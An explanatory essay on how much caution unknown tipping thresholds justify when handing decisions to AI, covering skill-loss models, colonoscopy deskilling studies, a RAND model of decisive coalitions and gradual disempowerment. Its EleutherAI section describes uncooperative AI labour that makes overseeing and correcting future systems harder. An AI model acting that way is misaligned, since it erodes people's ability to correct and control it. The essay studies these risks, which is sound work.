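# Unknown tipping thresholds and how much caution they justify in handing decisions to AI

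## What an unknown threshold is, and why it is asked about AI

Some systems change permanently once a quantity passes a certain level, and nobody knows beforehand what that level is. Warming, for example, can melt an ice sheet that later cooling would not rebuild within any period a government plans for. Economists call the level a threshold, and since the 1970s they have studied how far a sensible decision-maker should go when every further step might cross one. There is now a similar worry about artificial intelligence, that people may hand decisions to AI systems one at a time, each time for a good reason, and discover late that they cannot take them back.

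Suppose a software company gives its work to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. In the first year the agents write small pieces of code and engineers read every line. The engineers find few mistakes, so the agents move on to whole features and the engineers read only a sample. Later the agents review one another's code and take over the night shift, because they can repair an outage in minutes without waiting for an engineer to wake up. A few years in, the managers let the agents decide which features to build. Each move saves money, and the company could undo any one of them within a week or two of making it. Meanwhile it has stopped hiring junior engineers, the people who understood the older code have left, and the code has grown so large that no one has read all of it. The managers can still switch the agents off, but the business would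 stop within days and nobody on the staff could restart it. If one of these decisions passed a point of no return, no one could have said which.

The company is invented, but its first steps are now common. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that Claude wrote over 90 percent of its codebase in September 2026. That figure shows how much work has moved to Claude, but not whether Anthropic's engineers could take it back, which is what we would want to know.

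### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of story from one company to a whole society. In its account, no AI has to rebel or plot. Economies, states and cultures have served human interests tolerably well because they needed people to work, pay taxes, vote and buy things. Once machines do most of this better and more cheaply, that need weakens. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to look after its citizens than one that lives on taxes from their wages. Managers and officials who keep people involved despite the expense lose out to those who don't. Damage in one area also blocks repair in another. A company that profits from replacing people can spend part of the profit on changing the law and public opinion, so politics may fail to correct what the market has done. The paper concludes that the loss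 of human influence could become "effectively irreversible".

The argument depends heavily on the premise that institutions were kept in line by their need for human participation. It will seem weaker to readers who think that constitutions, or AI systems built to follow instructions, could do the same job. The argument also describes a direction and an end state, but doesn't specify the level of delegation at which the process would become permanent. The economics of thresholds starts from this problem of not knowing where the threshold is.

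### The terms, on a bookshelf

Someone is loading books onto an old shelf and doesn't know how much weight the plank will bear. The growing weight corresponds to the *delegation level*, meaning how much consequential decision-making people have handed over to AI. The *threshold* is the weight at which the plank cracks, or the delegation level beyond which the system changes in a way nobody can undo. Passing the threshold is a *crossing*, even if nobody notices. A plank can crack on the inside and sag only weeks later, and taking the books off does not mend it.

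Before adding more books, the owner has some opinion about where the threshold might be. Say she thinks that it lies somewhere between 0 and 100 kilograms and that every kilogram in that range is equally likely. This spread of probabilities is her *prior*. Now suppose that the shelf already holds 20 kilograms and that she would have noticed a crack. The threshold must be among the remaining 80, so the chance that the next kilogram crosses it is 1 in 80. That chance is the *hazard*: the probability that the next unit crosses the threshold, given that nothing has crossed it yet. At 50 kilograms the hazard is 1 in 50, and at 90 it is 1 in 10. In symbols, if F(x) is the prior probability that the threshold lies at or below level x, and f(x) is the density of the prior at x, then

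h(x) = f(x) / (1 − F(x)).

This result goes against the instinct of most people, who feel more relaxed about the next kilogram after seeing a shelf hold 90. They are partly right, because the owner should also have allowed for the possibility that the plank will hold anything that fits on it. Suppose she had given that possibility a 50 percent chance at the start and spread the other 50 percent evenly over the 100 kilograms. The hazard would still rise, but much more gently, from 1 in 180 at 20 kilograms to 1 in 110 at 90. By 90 kilograms, her confidence that the shelf has no weak point would have risen from 50 percent to about 91 percent. A good record is therefore evidence that there may be no threshold, but it also means that if there is one, it is close.

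The last term is the *loss from crossing*, which is the fall in present value that crossing the threshold causes. Present value is what a whole stream of future benefits and costs is worth today, with later ones usually counting for less. For the shelf, the loss covers the plank and whatever stood underneath, minus what the owner can salvage. The loss can depend on how much was on the shelf when it collapsed.

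The delegation level is much harder to measure than the weight on a shelf, because it has no unit like the kilogram. The share of code that AI writes and the share of a budget that it spends without a human signature each measure part of it.

### How far and how long

In the shelf example, risk comes only from adding weight. If the shelf has held 20 kilograms and the plank does not age, leaving the weight there for ten more years adds no risk. A toddler in the house creates a different kind of risk, because the child may pull the shelf down on any day, however little it holds. If the chance of that is 1 percent a year, it reaches almost 10 percent over ten years, even if the owner stops buying books. Deciding to add no more weight ends the first kind of risk but not the second, which accumulates over time.

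Lemoine and Traeger (2012), in *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, point to work on monetary policy and investment in which a sudden shift has a fixed probability in each period. A decision-maker there can reduce the damage but can't make the shift less likely. In their own climate model, the chance of crossing the threshold depends on policy, because the threshold is a temperature and emissions affect the temperature. Their policymaker learns that every temperature up to the highest reached so far was safe. Any probability assigned to a threshold at temperatures the world will never reach serves as the chance that there is no tipping point.

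Delegation to AI probably carries both kinds of risk, and they are hard to separate. An attacker may subvert a company's agents in any given month, so that risk grows with time, and perhaps with the delegation level too. Dependence looks more like the shelf, except that the plank ages, because even if a company freezes delegation at today's level, its engineers still forget skills and retire. A freeze would then be less safe than the simple model implies.

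These models come from the economics of natural resources and pollution, where the quantity that builds up might be a pollutant in the air or the total catch from a fishery. Lemoine and Traeger used the approach in a full numerical model of climate and the economy, in which possible tipping points raised the best near-term carbon tax by up to 45 percent. None of the models was made for AI, so applying them to AI requires an argument that their structure fits, which the economists do not provide.

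### Why the question is live in late 2026

The question is asked about AI partly because of how much work an agent can now finish alone. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures this with a "time horizon", which is how long a person would need to do the tasks that a model completes with a given likelihood, usually 50 or 80 percent. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast in public models and becoming harder to measure.

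METR's test tasks are tidier than most paid work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates of AI time horizons, the length of task that models can complete, on METR's scale with internal data from OpenAI and Google on real use. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, and OpenAI's figure grew more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. One reconstruction on METR's scale put the strongest models at 26.7 hours on 1 September, which Naam gives as 133 times OpenAI's own estimate of about 12 minutes for real work. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10 percent under every variation tried, but that a systematic error in the human timings could move the horizons themselves by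 a factor of 2.3 either way. That check covers only the benchmark, so it does not address Naam's objection about real work. The internal figures are probably the better guide to what a company can sensibly hand over to AI today, though the benchmark is a better guide to what it will be tempted to hand over next.

Anthropic's safety policy already provides a small example of how hard it can be to tell whether a level has been passed. The policy sets a trigger, roughly a doubling of the pace of AI progress attributable to AI doing the research, and in early November 2026 the company told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read the policy and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and judged that Anthropic had already met it. Outsiders can't easily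 settle the matter, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. This trigger is not a threshold in the sense used here, because meeting it need not be permanent and Anthropic defined it in advance, whereas a true threshold would have no written definition.

The other reason is a public dispute. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by the news site Axios on 25 November 2026, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, pass authority to superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Supporters start from self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive less once statistics show that the cars drive more safely than they do. They reason the same way about curing diseases and preventing disasters, where past some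 point refusing to hand over decisions leads to avoidable deaths. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in February that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over". Amodei has also said that people will want to stay in charge of many things even where they decide worse than AI.

Rival executives objected. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," wrote Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future", and the headline of TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* presents him as worried about irreversibility, which is what makes a threshold matter. On 30 November he and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026)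 reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that labs would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Those limits apply to what AI can do, which can change without a change in the delegation level, or how much people let AI decide, and vice versa.

Amodei rejected the Axios account the day it appeared, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will. He wrote that gains in efficiency or security never justify giving up a society's legitimacy or its right to govern itself; Axios said it stood by its reporting (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but described his view of automating particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish, as "mixed" (Constantin, 2026,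 *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). He would accept limits on letting AI build the next AI too autonomously. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*).

So the chief executives all publicly oppose handing over government, while selling products that take over tasks. It is still unclear whether delegating enough tasks could amount to delegating government without anyone having decided to. The self-driving argument doesn't settle this, because it compares AI with people one decision at a time and leaves out the risk of moving closer to a threshold. Critics reply that this is a slippery slope, but they assume a point of no return without offering evidence for one. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic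 futures, gave a reason to doubt that such a point is near. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports his remark that people who think a handover is inevitable would, five or ten years ago, have expected models as good as today's to cause far more joblessness and disempowerment than they have. This is the same kind of evidence as the 90 kilograms on the shelf, and it counts only if the damage would have shown by now.

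### More cautious than what?

How much extra caution an unknown threshold justifies depends on what it is compared with. If the shelf's owner knew that the plank would crack at 50 kilograms, she would load 49. If she knew only that it would crack somewhere between 0 and 100, she might stop at 20 if a glass cabinet stood underneath, or at 70 if there were only carpet below. Compared with the known threshold, not knowing makes her 29 kilograms more cautious in the first case and 21 kilograms less cautious in the second. Compared with an unbreakable shelf that is full at 100 kilograms, she is more cautious in both cases. The 45 percent from Lemoine and Traeger is the second kind of comparison, against a model with no tipping points. People who argue about delegation seldom say which comparison they mean, and this may cause some of their disagreement.

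The first step is to establish whether lost human skill, or a society's lost control over its institutions, really has a point of no return, since otherwise the threshold models have little to offer. If the models fit well enough, one can calculate a stopping level, which is the level of delegation at which the gain from one more unit no longer covers the hazard times the loss. This calculation generously assumes that a crossing would be noticed at once. The climate models then give an idea of how much extra caution results when economists put in numbers. After that, the assumption has to be dropped, because a crossing may stay hidden for years and because a company or country that stops may see a rival carry on towards a threshold they share. Rules about pace and about keeping the means to reverse come last because they depend on all the earlier steps.

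## Checking whether lost human skill has a point of no return

People get worse at things they stop doing, and this probably applies to work they hand to AI. The threshold models also require a level of delegation past which the skill stays lost even if people later want it back. Two mathematical models from 2026 describe how such a level could arise. Studies of doctors and students who use AI have had mixed results, and most measure how far skill declines rather than whether it can return.

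### How reliance can feed on itself

Take an engineer who does many similar tasks and hands some of them to AI. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, describe such a person with two numbers. Her skill, s, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the best possible performance. Her delegation level, p, is the share of tasks she hands over. The AI has a fixed skill, a, on the same scale as hers. The two numbers change over time as follows:

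ds/dt = s(1 − s) × [(1 − p)(1 − s) − Δps]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]

The top equation describes how practice changes the engineer's skill. She learns from the tasks she keeps, a share 1 − p of the total, and learns more the further she is from perfect. Her skill decays with the tasks she gives away, and Δ sets how strong the decay is. The bottom equation describes how her trust in the AI changes. The terms (1 − s)² and (1 − a)² measure how badly she and the AI do the work. She delegates more when her work is worse than the AI's and less when it is better, and κ sets how quickly she adjusts. The factors in front of the brackets keep her skill and the share she delegates between 0 and 1.

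Suppose her employer fixes the share p of tasks she delegates, so that only the top equation matters. Her skill then settles at (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp). With a decay strength Δ of 2, she ends at 0.82 if she delegates a tenth of her tasks, 0.60 if she delegates a quarter, and 0.33 if she delegates half. The level she settles at falls as she delegates more, but it never drops suddenly, and her skill recovers if the employer lowers the share again.

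The picture changes when she sets the level herself. Delegating means less practice, less practice makes her work worse, and worse work makes the AI look like the better choice, so she delegates more. Huang and Vishnoi prove that this loop has two stable end states. In one she has full skill and delegates nothing, and in the other she has no skill and delegates everything. Between them lies a saddle point, which works like the top of a mountain pass: a ball can rest there, but a small push sends it down into one valley or the other. At the saddle point she is exactly as good as the AI, so she has no reason to change how much she delegates, and practice exactly makes up for decay. That happens at

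s = a,  p = (1 − a)/(1 − a + Δa).

For an AI skill of 0.5 and a decay strength of 2, p is 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or one third.

A boundary curve through the saddle point gives, for each skill level, the delegation level that separates the two outcomes. This threshold never falls as skill rises, so beginners are the most vulnerable to becoming dependent. Two engineers can start out almost identical, yet the one just below the curve ends up fully skilled while the one just above it ends up fully dependent.

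The engineer would have trouble noticing any of this. Huang and Vishnoi also prove that someone who starts out worse than the AI gets better results with it at first, but later does worse than if she had practised alone. The better the AI, the longer the early benefit can last. The proof depends on the assumption that a person who practises without AI eventually becomes perfect at the task. In a job where the AI gets close to perfect and no human does, depending on it would improve the work, and the lost skill would matter only when the AI failed or somebody had to check it.

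### A boundary that moves as AI improves

If the AI's skill rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the decay strength stays at 2, the saddle point moves to a delegation level of 0.2/(0.2 + 1.6), or about 11 percent.

An engineer with a skill of 0.8 who delegates a quarter of her tasks may recover her skill or lose it, depending on how good the AI is. With the weaker AI she is safe, because the boundary is one third at a skill of 0.5 and cannot be lower at 0.8. Her skill slips a little at first, but she still does better work than the AI, so she takes tasks back and recovers. With the stronger AI, the boundary at her skill level is 11 percent, far below the quarter she delegates. The same slip now leaves her worse than the AI, so she hands over more tasks and slides towards full dependence.

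Huang and Vishnoi prove the general version. At every skill level, better AI lowers the boundary or leaves it where it is, so more starting points end in low skill. For any starting point, however little the person delegates, a good enough AI puts her on the side that leads to low skill, and the boundary falls towards zero as the AI approaches perfection. They also ran a version in which the AI improves while the person works, and the boundary can then move past people who would have stayed skilled with a weaker AI. A delegation level that was safe last year may therefore be unsafe this year, which is a problem for any stopping rule that treats levels already reached as safe.

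The two end states persisted under most of the changes that Huang and Vishnoi tried. If the engineer learns something by studying the AI's output, the low end state rises above zero but remains. If the AI works better for skilled users, as it may when someone has to guide it through a long piece of writing, novices gain less from it and have less reason to rely on it, while experts may rely on it for longer. Overestimating the AI has the same effect on people's reliance as a real improvement in it.

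Still, nobody has fitted the model to data from real people. Huang and Vishnoi present it as a guide to possible kinds of behaviour, and their worked example of fitting it uses invented data. It seems especially unrealistic that the skilled engineer ends up delegating nothing, since professionals hand dull work to assistants who are worse at it than they are to save time. Huang and Vishnoi note that performance can include time and effort, but the model uses a single score for a whole class of tasks, so it can't represent someone who settles into a pattern where they keep the interesting tasks and delegate the rest.

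### Whether the skill can come back

In this model, skill can recover after crossing the boundary. If the employer takes the AI away, p becomes zero and, by the top equation, skill rises from any level above zero. With a decay strength of 2, complete delegation lowers the engineer's skill from 0.5 to 0.1 in about 5.1 units of the model's time, and practice without AI restores it to 0.5 in about 3.1. She is trapped only as long as she decides how much to delegate by comparing this week's results. A manager or a training scheme could get her out, though the work would suffer in the meantime.

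A stronger claim comes from Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, who argue that dependence on AI becomes practically irreversible. In the same letters as before, their equations are

ds/dt = α(s + ε)(1 − s)(1 − p) − βsp

dp/dt = p(1 − p) × [γ(a − s) + δq]

α is the speed of learning and β the speed of forgetting. ε, normally 0.01, represents the ability to relearn a skill from nothing, for instance through schools. People delegate more when the AI outperforms them and when others around them delegate more. γ and δ are the strengths of these two effects, and q is the average delegation level around them. Like Huang and Vishnoi's model, this one has two stable end states with a saddle point between them.

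Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people, with some random variation, at different levels of AI capability. Average skill stayed above 0.80 when AI capability was below 0.80, but fell to 0.594 at a capability of 0.85, 0.162 at 0.90 and 0.045 at 0.95. They place the critical value at about 0.85, where the drop is steepest, though other settings moved it between roughly 0.82 and 0.92. This value is a level of AI capability, so it doesn't show how much delegation is too much. It probably also depends on people's initial skill, which is about 0.8 in the simulation, because AI has to be about that good before it outperforms them.

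The world passed this value some time ago by the paper's own measure. The average ratio of AI test scores to human experts' scores was 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. Park and colleagues treat these ratios as upper bounds, since tests may overstate what AI can do in real work. Naam's comparison of benchmarks with internal company data also suggests that they do.

Park and colleagues also tested making people practise. With an AI capability of 0.9 and no practice rule, average skill ended at 0.159. Having people do 20 percent of their tasks without AI raised it to 0.305, which the paper reports as 92 percent more capability, but this is still less than a third of full skill. Average skill passed 0.5, the level the paper marks as resilient, only when people did 40 percent of their tasks without AI. Random AI outages had a similar effect because they also force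 people to practise. With the AI unavailable a quarter of the time, skill ended at 0.346 instead of 0.127. If these figures are roughly right, people would have to practise much more than one day a week to stay capable of taking over from AI.

The case for irreversibility is weaker than the paper's wording suggests. The paper argues that learning builds on existing skill, so someone with almost none learns almost nothing. It says in one passage that returning to half of full skill takes about 2,000 units of time, and in its discussion it mentions centuries of practice after a decade of delegation. But the 2,000 figure seems to be based on learning staying as slow as it is at the lowest skill level, whereas in the equation learning speeds up as skill returns. Elsewhere the paper gives a recovery time of 78 units, which matches the equation's result for a rise from 0.01 to 0.5. Under complete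 delegation, the fall from 0.5 to 0.01 takes about 130 units, so in this model too, skill returns faster once the AI is gone than it was lost.

In *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) propose a "surrender threshold" beyond which people find it hard to take decisions back from AI. Yet they accept that relearning a skill is much faster than learning it the first time, which agrees with what psychologists have long found about memory. Their concern is that "recovery requires time that the moment of re-entry does not grant". A pilot or a surgeon who has to take over in an emergency, for example, can't stop for three months of retraining.

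Permanent loss is more plausible for a profession than for a person. An engineer who has forgotten how to repair a system can ask a colleague, but if every colleague has forgotten or retired, she has to work it out from whatever they wrote down. In Park and colleagues' equations this would appear as a smaller ε, so they recommend protecting training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships. Raising ε from 0.01 to 0.25 cuts the recovery time from 78 units to 28. But recovery takes a finite time even at the lower value, and neither model includes a way for a profession to lose its last teacher, which is the strongest reason to expect a point of no return.

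An old objection is that losing a skill often does no harm. Margondai and colleagues cite Socrates' warning, in Plato, that writing would make people forgetful, and they grant that neither writing nor the calculator caused the feared collapse. They answer that those tools each replaced one narrow function, whereas AI can replace judgment itself. Park and colleagues make a similar argument with numbers, assuming that calculators cover about 1 percent of mental tasks and that AI will cover about 80 percent by 2030. They also tested whether it helps people to put the time they save into another skill. In their simulation it helped while AI was good at only one of two skills, but not once it was good at both. Passing the point of no return therefore does less harm where AI is reliable and its reach is narrow. The objection is weaker for the skill of checking AI's work, which people need because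 AI is doing everything else.

### What studies of people have found

The best clinical evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, a bowel examination in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI to spot adenomas in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the AI arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors who did these examinations had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

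The AI may not explain all of that drop. The study did not randomise doctors to use AI or not, and the two groups of patients differed. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from the waiting list, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. The two centres with the highest detection rates fell furthest, as would be expected if their earlier rates had been high by chance. Detection of advanced adenomas hardly changed. Perhaps the strongest evidence is that examinations done with AI in the later period found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of cases, also below the earlier 28.4 percent. Randomised trials generally find that AI raises detection, so something about the patients or the clinics may have changed as well. The researchers still found a decline after adjusting for age and sex. They suggest instead that such trials overstate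 the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided skill it has already weakened. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of clinicians losing skill.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial in which 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while they used it, and after it was removed. Among the six experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a growth of at least 5 millimetres was 28.3 percent before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent after its removal. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the shares were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 percent. Neither group differed significantly between the first and last phases. For the experienced doctors, the odds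 of finding a growth after AI was removed were 0.93 times the odds before it was introduced, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That interval is consistent with a modest loss, but not with one as large as the odds ratio of 0.69 that Budzyń and colleagues estimated in Poland.

The two studies are only roughly comparable. The Norwegian doctors judged the size of growths by eye instead of waiting for laboratory results, and three of the less experienced ones performed only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right if doctors regain the lost skill once the AI is gone. This is plausible, but neither study could show it. The Polish doctors kept using AI on other days, so they had no recovery phase. The Norwegian trial did not test how doctors performed without AI during the period when they were using it, so it could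 not show whether their skill fell and then recovered.

Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI held steady after AI was introduced. The commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called this "a reassuring signal". But doctors also improve through ordinary experience over three years, which could hide a loss of skill.

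For students, the main evidence is a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues in high-school mathematics. Park and colleagues report that, after four 90-minute sessions, students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17 percent lower than a control group on exams without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers removed the deficit, though *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration* more carefully describes the deficit as "largely avoided". The result is a good argument for tools that make students do the work, but it is weaker evidence of forgetting, because students who score below a control group may never have learned the material. Huang and Vishnoi also cite 2026 work by Liu and colleagues, and by Shen and Tamkin, among studies in which people did better with AI and then retained less or performed worse without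 it.

Park and colleagues turned several such results into rates of forgetting: 4.7 percent per session for the students, 2 percent per week for the Polish doctors, 1 percent per month for people who navigate by GPS and 0.2 percent per month for airline pilots. Each rate comes from a single number, so almost any model of decline could have matched it. Some conversions are also doubtful. For the pilots, for example, they treated a 38 percent failure rate on a simulator task as a 38 percent loss of skill in every pilot.

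The paper's larger test uses school mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with internet use as a proxy for delegation. A model with three parameters fit the 102 scores closely. But the test took internet use as given and fitted only the equation for skill, so it left out the feedback loop that produces the critical value. On the OECD average score, which has only seven data points, the model beat a smooth logistic decline by 1.7 on the Akaike criterion, a standard score for comparing models. Statisticians rarely choose between models on a difference that small.

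Park and colleagues acknowledge much of this themselves. They write that current evidence supports the rates of decay but not the two end states or the critical value, and they call the critical value "a model-derived hypothesis rather than an established empirical fact". They also list slow recovery after AI is removed as a prediction that still needs testing. They do offer the hint-giving tutor as early support because its students "recovered fully", but those students had not fallen behind in the first place.

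None of the studies described here tested for a threshold. The students took exams without AI, but a lower score does not show whether they could later catch up. The Norwegian trial comes closest to a study of recovery, since it followed doctors through a whole phase after AI was withdrawn. For an individual worker, it is sensible to assume for now that skill is lost gradually and that retraining can mostly restore it. Each decision to delegate more should take into account the retraining it may require, which can be substantial, but that doesn't call for the extra caution that an irreversible threshold would.

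### Telling a threshold from steady decline

A steady decline in skill and a decline with a tipping point can produce the same data for years, because in both cases people who delegate more perform worse on their own. The difference appears when people who were made to delegate different amounts for a while can again choose how much to delegate.

To check for a point of no return, researchers could take several hundred workers of similar skill and randomly assign them to delegate 5, 15, 25 or 40 percent of their tasks to AI for a few months. For the next year or more, the workers would decide for themselves how much to delegate. Throughout, the researchers would pick some tasks at random for each worker to do without AI. Huang and Vishnoi recommend such random checks because people choose which tasks to keep, and if they keep the easy ones, their results will overstate their skill.

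If skill simply declines with use of AI and has one resting point, the groups should drift back together once they all have the same freedom. If the loop is real, they should drift apart, with workers who started below the boundary taking tasks back and those above it handing over more, until few people are left in the middle. Giving some workers a better AI should move the boundary down. Huang and Vishnoi say their account would be in doubt if a person's position relative to the fitted boundary did not predict later skill, if early reliance made no difference after accounting for initial skill, or if better AI failed to shift the boundary as predicted.

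If the AI is taken away, skill should return whether Huang and Vishnoi's model is right or the decline is ordinary, so a recovery would not be evidence against the boundary. It would be evidence against irreversibility, especially if relearning took no longer than forgetting had. The researchers could learn more by giving the AI back afterwards. If the loop is real, people whose retraining lifted them across the boundary should keep their skill, while those whose retraining stopped short should become dependent again.

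A company with a few hundred employees could run all of this within two or three years, but it could not test the most important case, in which a profession stops training newcomers and its last experts retire. There are too few professions to assign at random, and getting a result would take a generation.

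## Checking whether a society could lose control gradually and for good

An institution can lose the ability to take decisions back even if everyone in it could relearn the work, because votes, contracts, laws and budgets can prevent this. Researchers cannot randomly assign countries to lose control, so the evidence consists mostly of models and arguments. The economists' threshold models apply to delegation if four conditions hold: something builds up as people hand over decisions, the system starts to behave differently when the buildup reaches some level, people cannot undo the change afterwards, and nobody knows the level in advance.

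### What builds up

As AI takes over more decisions, contracts with AI suppliers, software that only the AI can run, and jobs left unfilled also accumulate, and these are harder to count. RAND, an American policy research institute, has proposed a way to measure part of this in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026). The paper uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into one choice, to examine who has the power to decide. A coalition is *decisive* if it gets its way whenever its members agree, whatever everyone else wants. It is *minimal* if losing any one member would end that power. Moon and Boudreaux track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

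In a committee of five people that allocates a city's repair budget by majority vote, any three who agree can decide, so there are ten minimal coalitions, all human. Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways for AI to erode human agency in such a group. AI can push people out of the decision, as when the city automates part of the work and abolishes two seats. It can join the deciding group, as when the city gives vacant seats to AI systems. It can also choose the options that people vote on. The table covers changes of membership.

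| Committee | Minimal coalitions | Votes needed | All human | All AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 10 | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Three people, two seats abolished | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Three people, two AIs | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Two people, three AIs | 10 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Two people, three AIs that always agree | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Putting two AIs on the committee changes who is in the coalitions but not their number or size. The three people can still decide alone, but only if they all agree. Once a third AI replaces one of the people, the remaining two can't decide anything without an AI's vote. If the three AIs are copies of one model and always vote alike, they win every time, and the list shrinks to one coalition, made up of those three AIs.

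The table doesn't change when an AI chooses the options. Suppose all five members are people, and an AI sorts through forty proposed repairs and sends them the best six. Any three members can choose among the six, but even all five can't choose a bridge the AI left out, because they never hear of it. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview, Boudreaux calls this the most subtle of the three mechanisms and "practically invisible".

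The last row of the table is the RAND model's end state, "a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices". Whether this is alarming depends on who is in the coalition. A five-person committee that must decide unanimously also has only one minimal coalition, the whole committee.

Delegation builds up in a way that people can count, at least where a group votes under written rules. Moon and Boudreaux acknowledge that there is no widely accepted measure for a whole society. Adding the committee's AI seats to an army's or a bank's would mean little.

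### Whether there is a level at which things change

The committee has an obvious threshold if it can change its own membership by majority vote. While it has two AIs, the three people can vote them off. Once it has three, the people need at least one AI's vote to remove any of them. Adding the third AI therefore crosses the threshold, unless somebody outside the committee, such as the city's voters, can dissolve the committee. In that case, adding the third AI is a mistake that an election can correct.

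EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, published a model in 2026 in which people usually lose control gradually, without any such moment. The model covers only the work of building new AI systems, which AI increasingly does itself, and not society as a whole. It divides this AI labour into two pools. Cooperative labour helps people oversee and correct the next generation of systems, while uncooperative labour makes this harder. Each pool tends to reproduce itself, and cooperative labour also produces some uncooperative labour by accident. People and cooperative AIs find and fix some of the problems.

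On EleutherAI's central estimates, the uncooperative share starts at 5 percent, passes 10 percent about 1.4 years after AI labour equals human labour, then rises slowly towards 25 percent over many years. EleutherAI treats anything above 10 percent as high risk, though it admits this line is somewhat arbitrary. Nothing special happens when AI overtakes people, and no single handover decides the outcome. Failure can still be fast without a sudden break. Among the simulated futures that end above 20 percent, the fastest quarter pass that mark within about five months of AI labour equalling human labour.

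These levels deserve little trust. The model assumes that all the misbehaviour seen in today's AI reproduces itself, which EleutherAI says is not yet true. If only a tenth of it did, the uncooperative share would end up near 1.5 percent. The smoothness also comes partly from the model's assumption that its main rates stay constant. When EleutherAI lets accidental production jump suddenly, failure becomes abrupt.

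A smooth decline can also hide a threshold, as it does for Huang and Vishnoi's engineer, whose starting point determines the outcome. On EleutherAI's central path, by contrast, starting with less uncooperative labour leads to the same long-run level. A point of no return could still exist at higher levels, where EleutherAI does not trust its own model.

The speed of correction does change the outcome. If people fixed known problems about six times faster, the uncooperative share would stay below 10 percent. If they fixed them more slowly than the central estimate, uncooperative labour would take over completely. In the model, this speed matters relative to the growth of AI labour, so slower growth helps in the same way as faster fixing. This tipping point concerns the pace of delegation, whereas the economists' threshold is a level.

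In other models, the threshold is an assumption. The workshop paper *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) assumes a critical level of institutional capacity, roughly the expertise and resources people need to contest AI decisions. Below that level, rebuilding would cost more than any institution would rationally spend. In Sahoo's simulations, capacity falls to the critical level in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as formal ways to contest decisions. These estimates depend on how fast capacity declines in the model, and they are not evidence that the critical level exists.

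Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of how AI could cause permanent harm, add that several changes can combine to cause a rapid loss of control without any true threshold, meaning a level at which the dynamics change. People would still have good reason to be careful in that case, but if they went too far, they could recover control. For now, thresholds are easy to find in particular institutions but only a conjecture for society as a whole.

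### Whether the loss would be permanent

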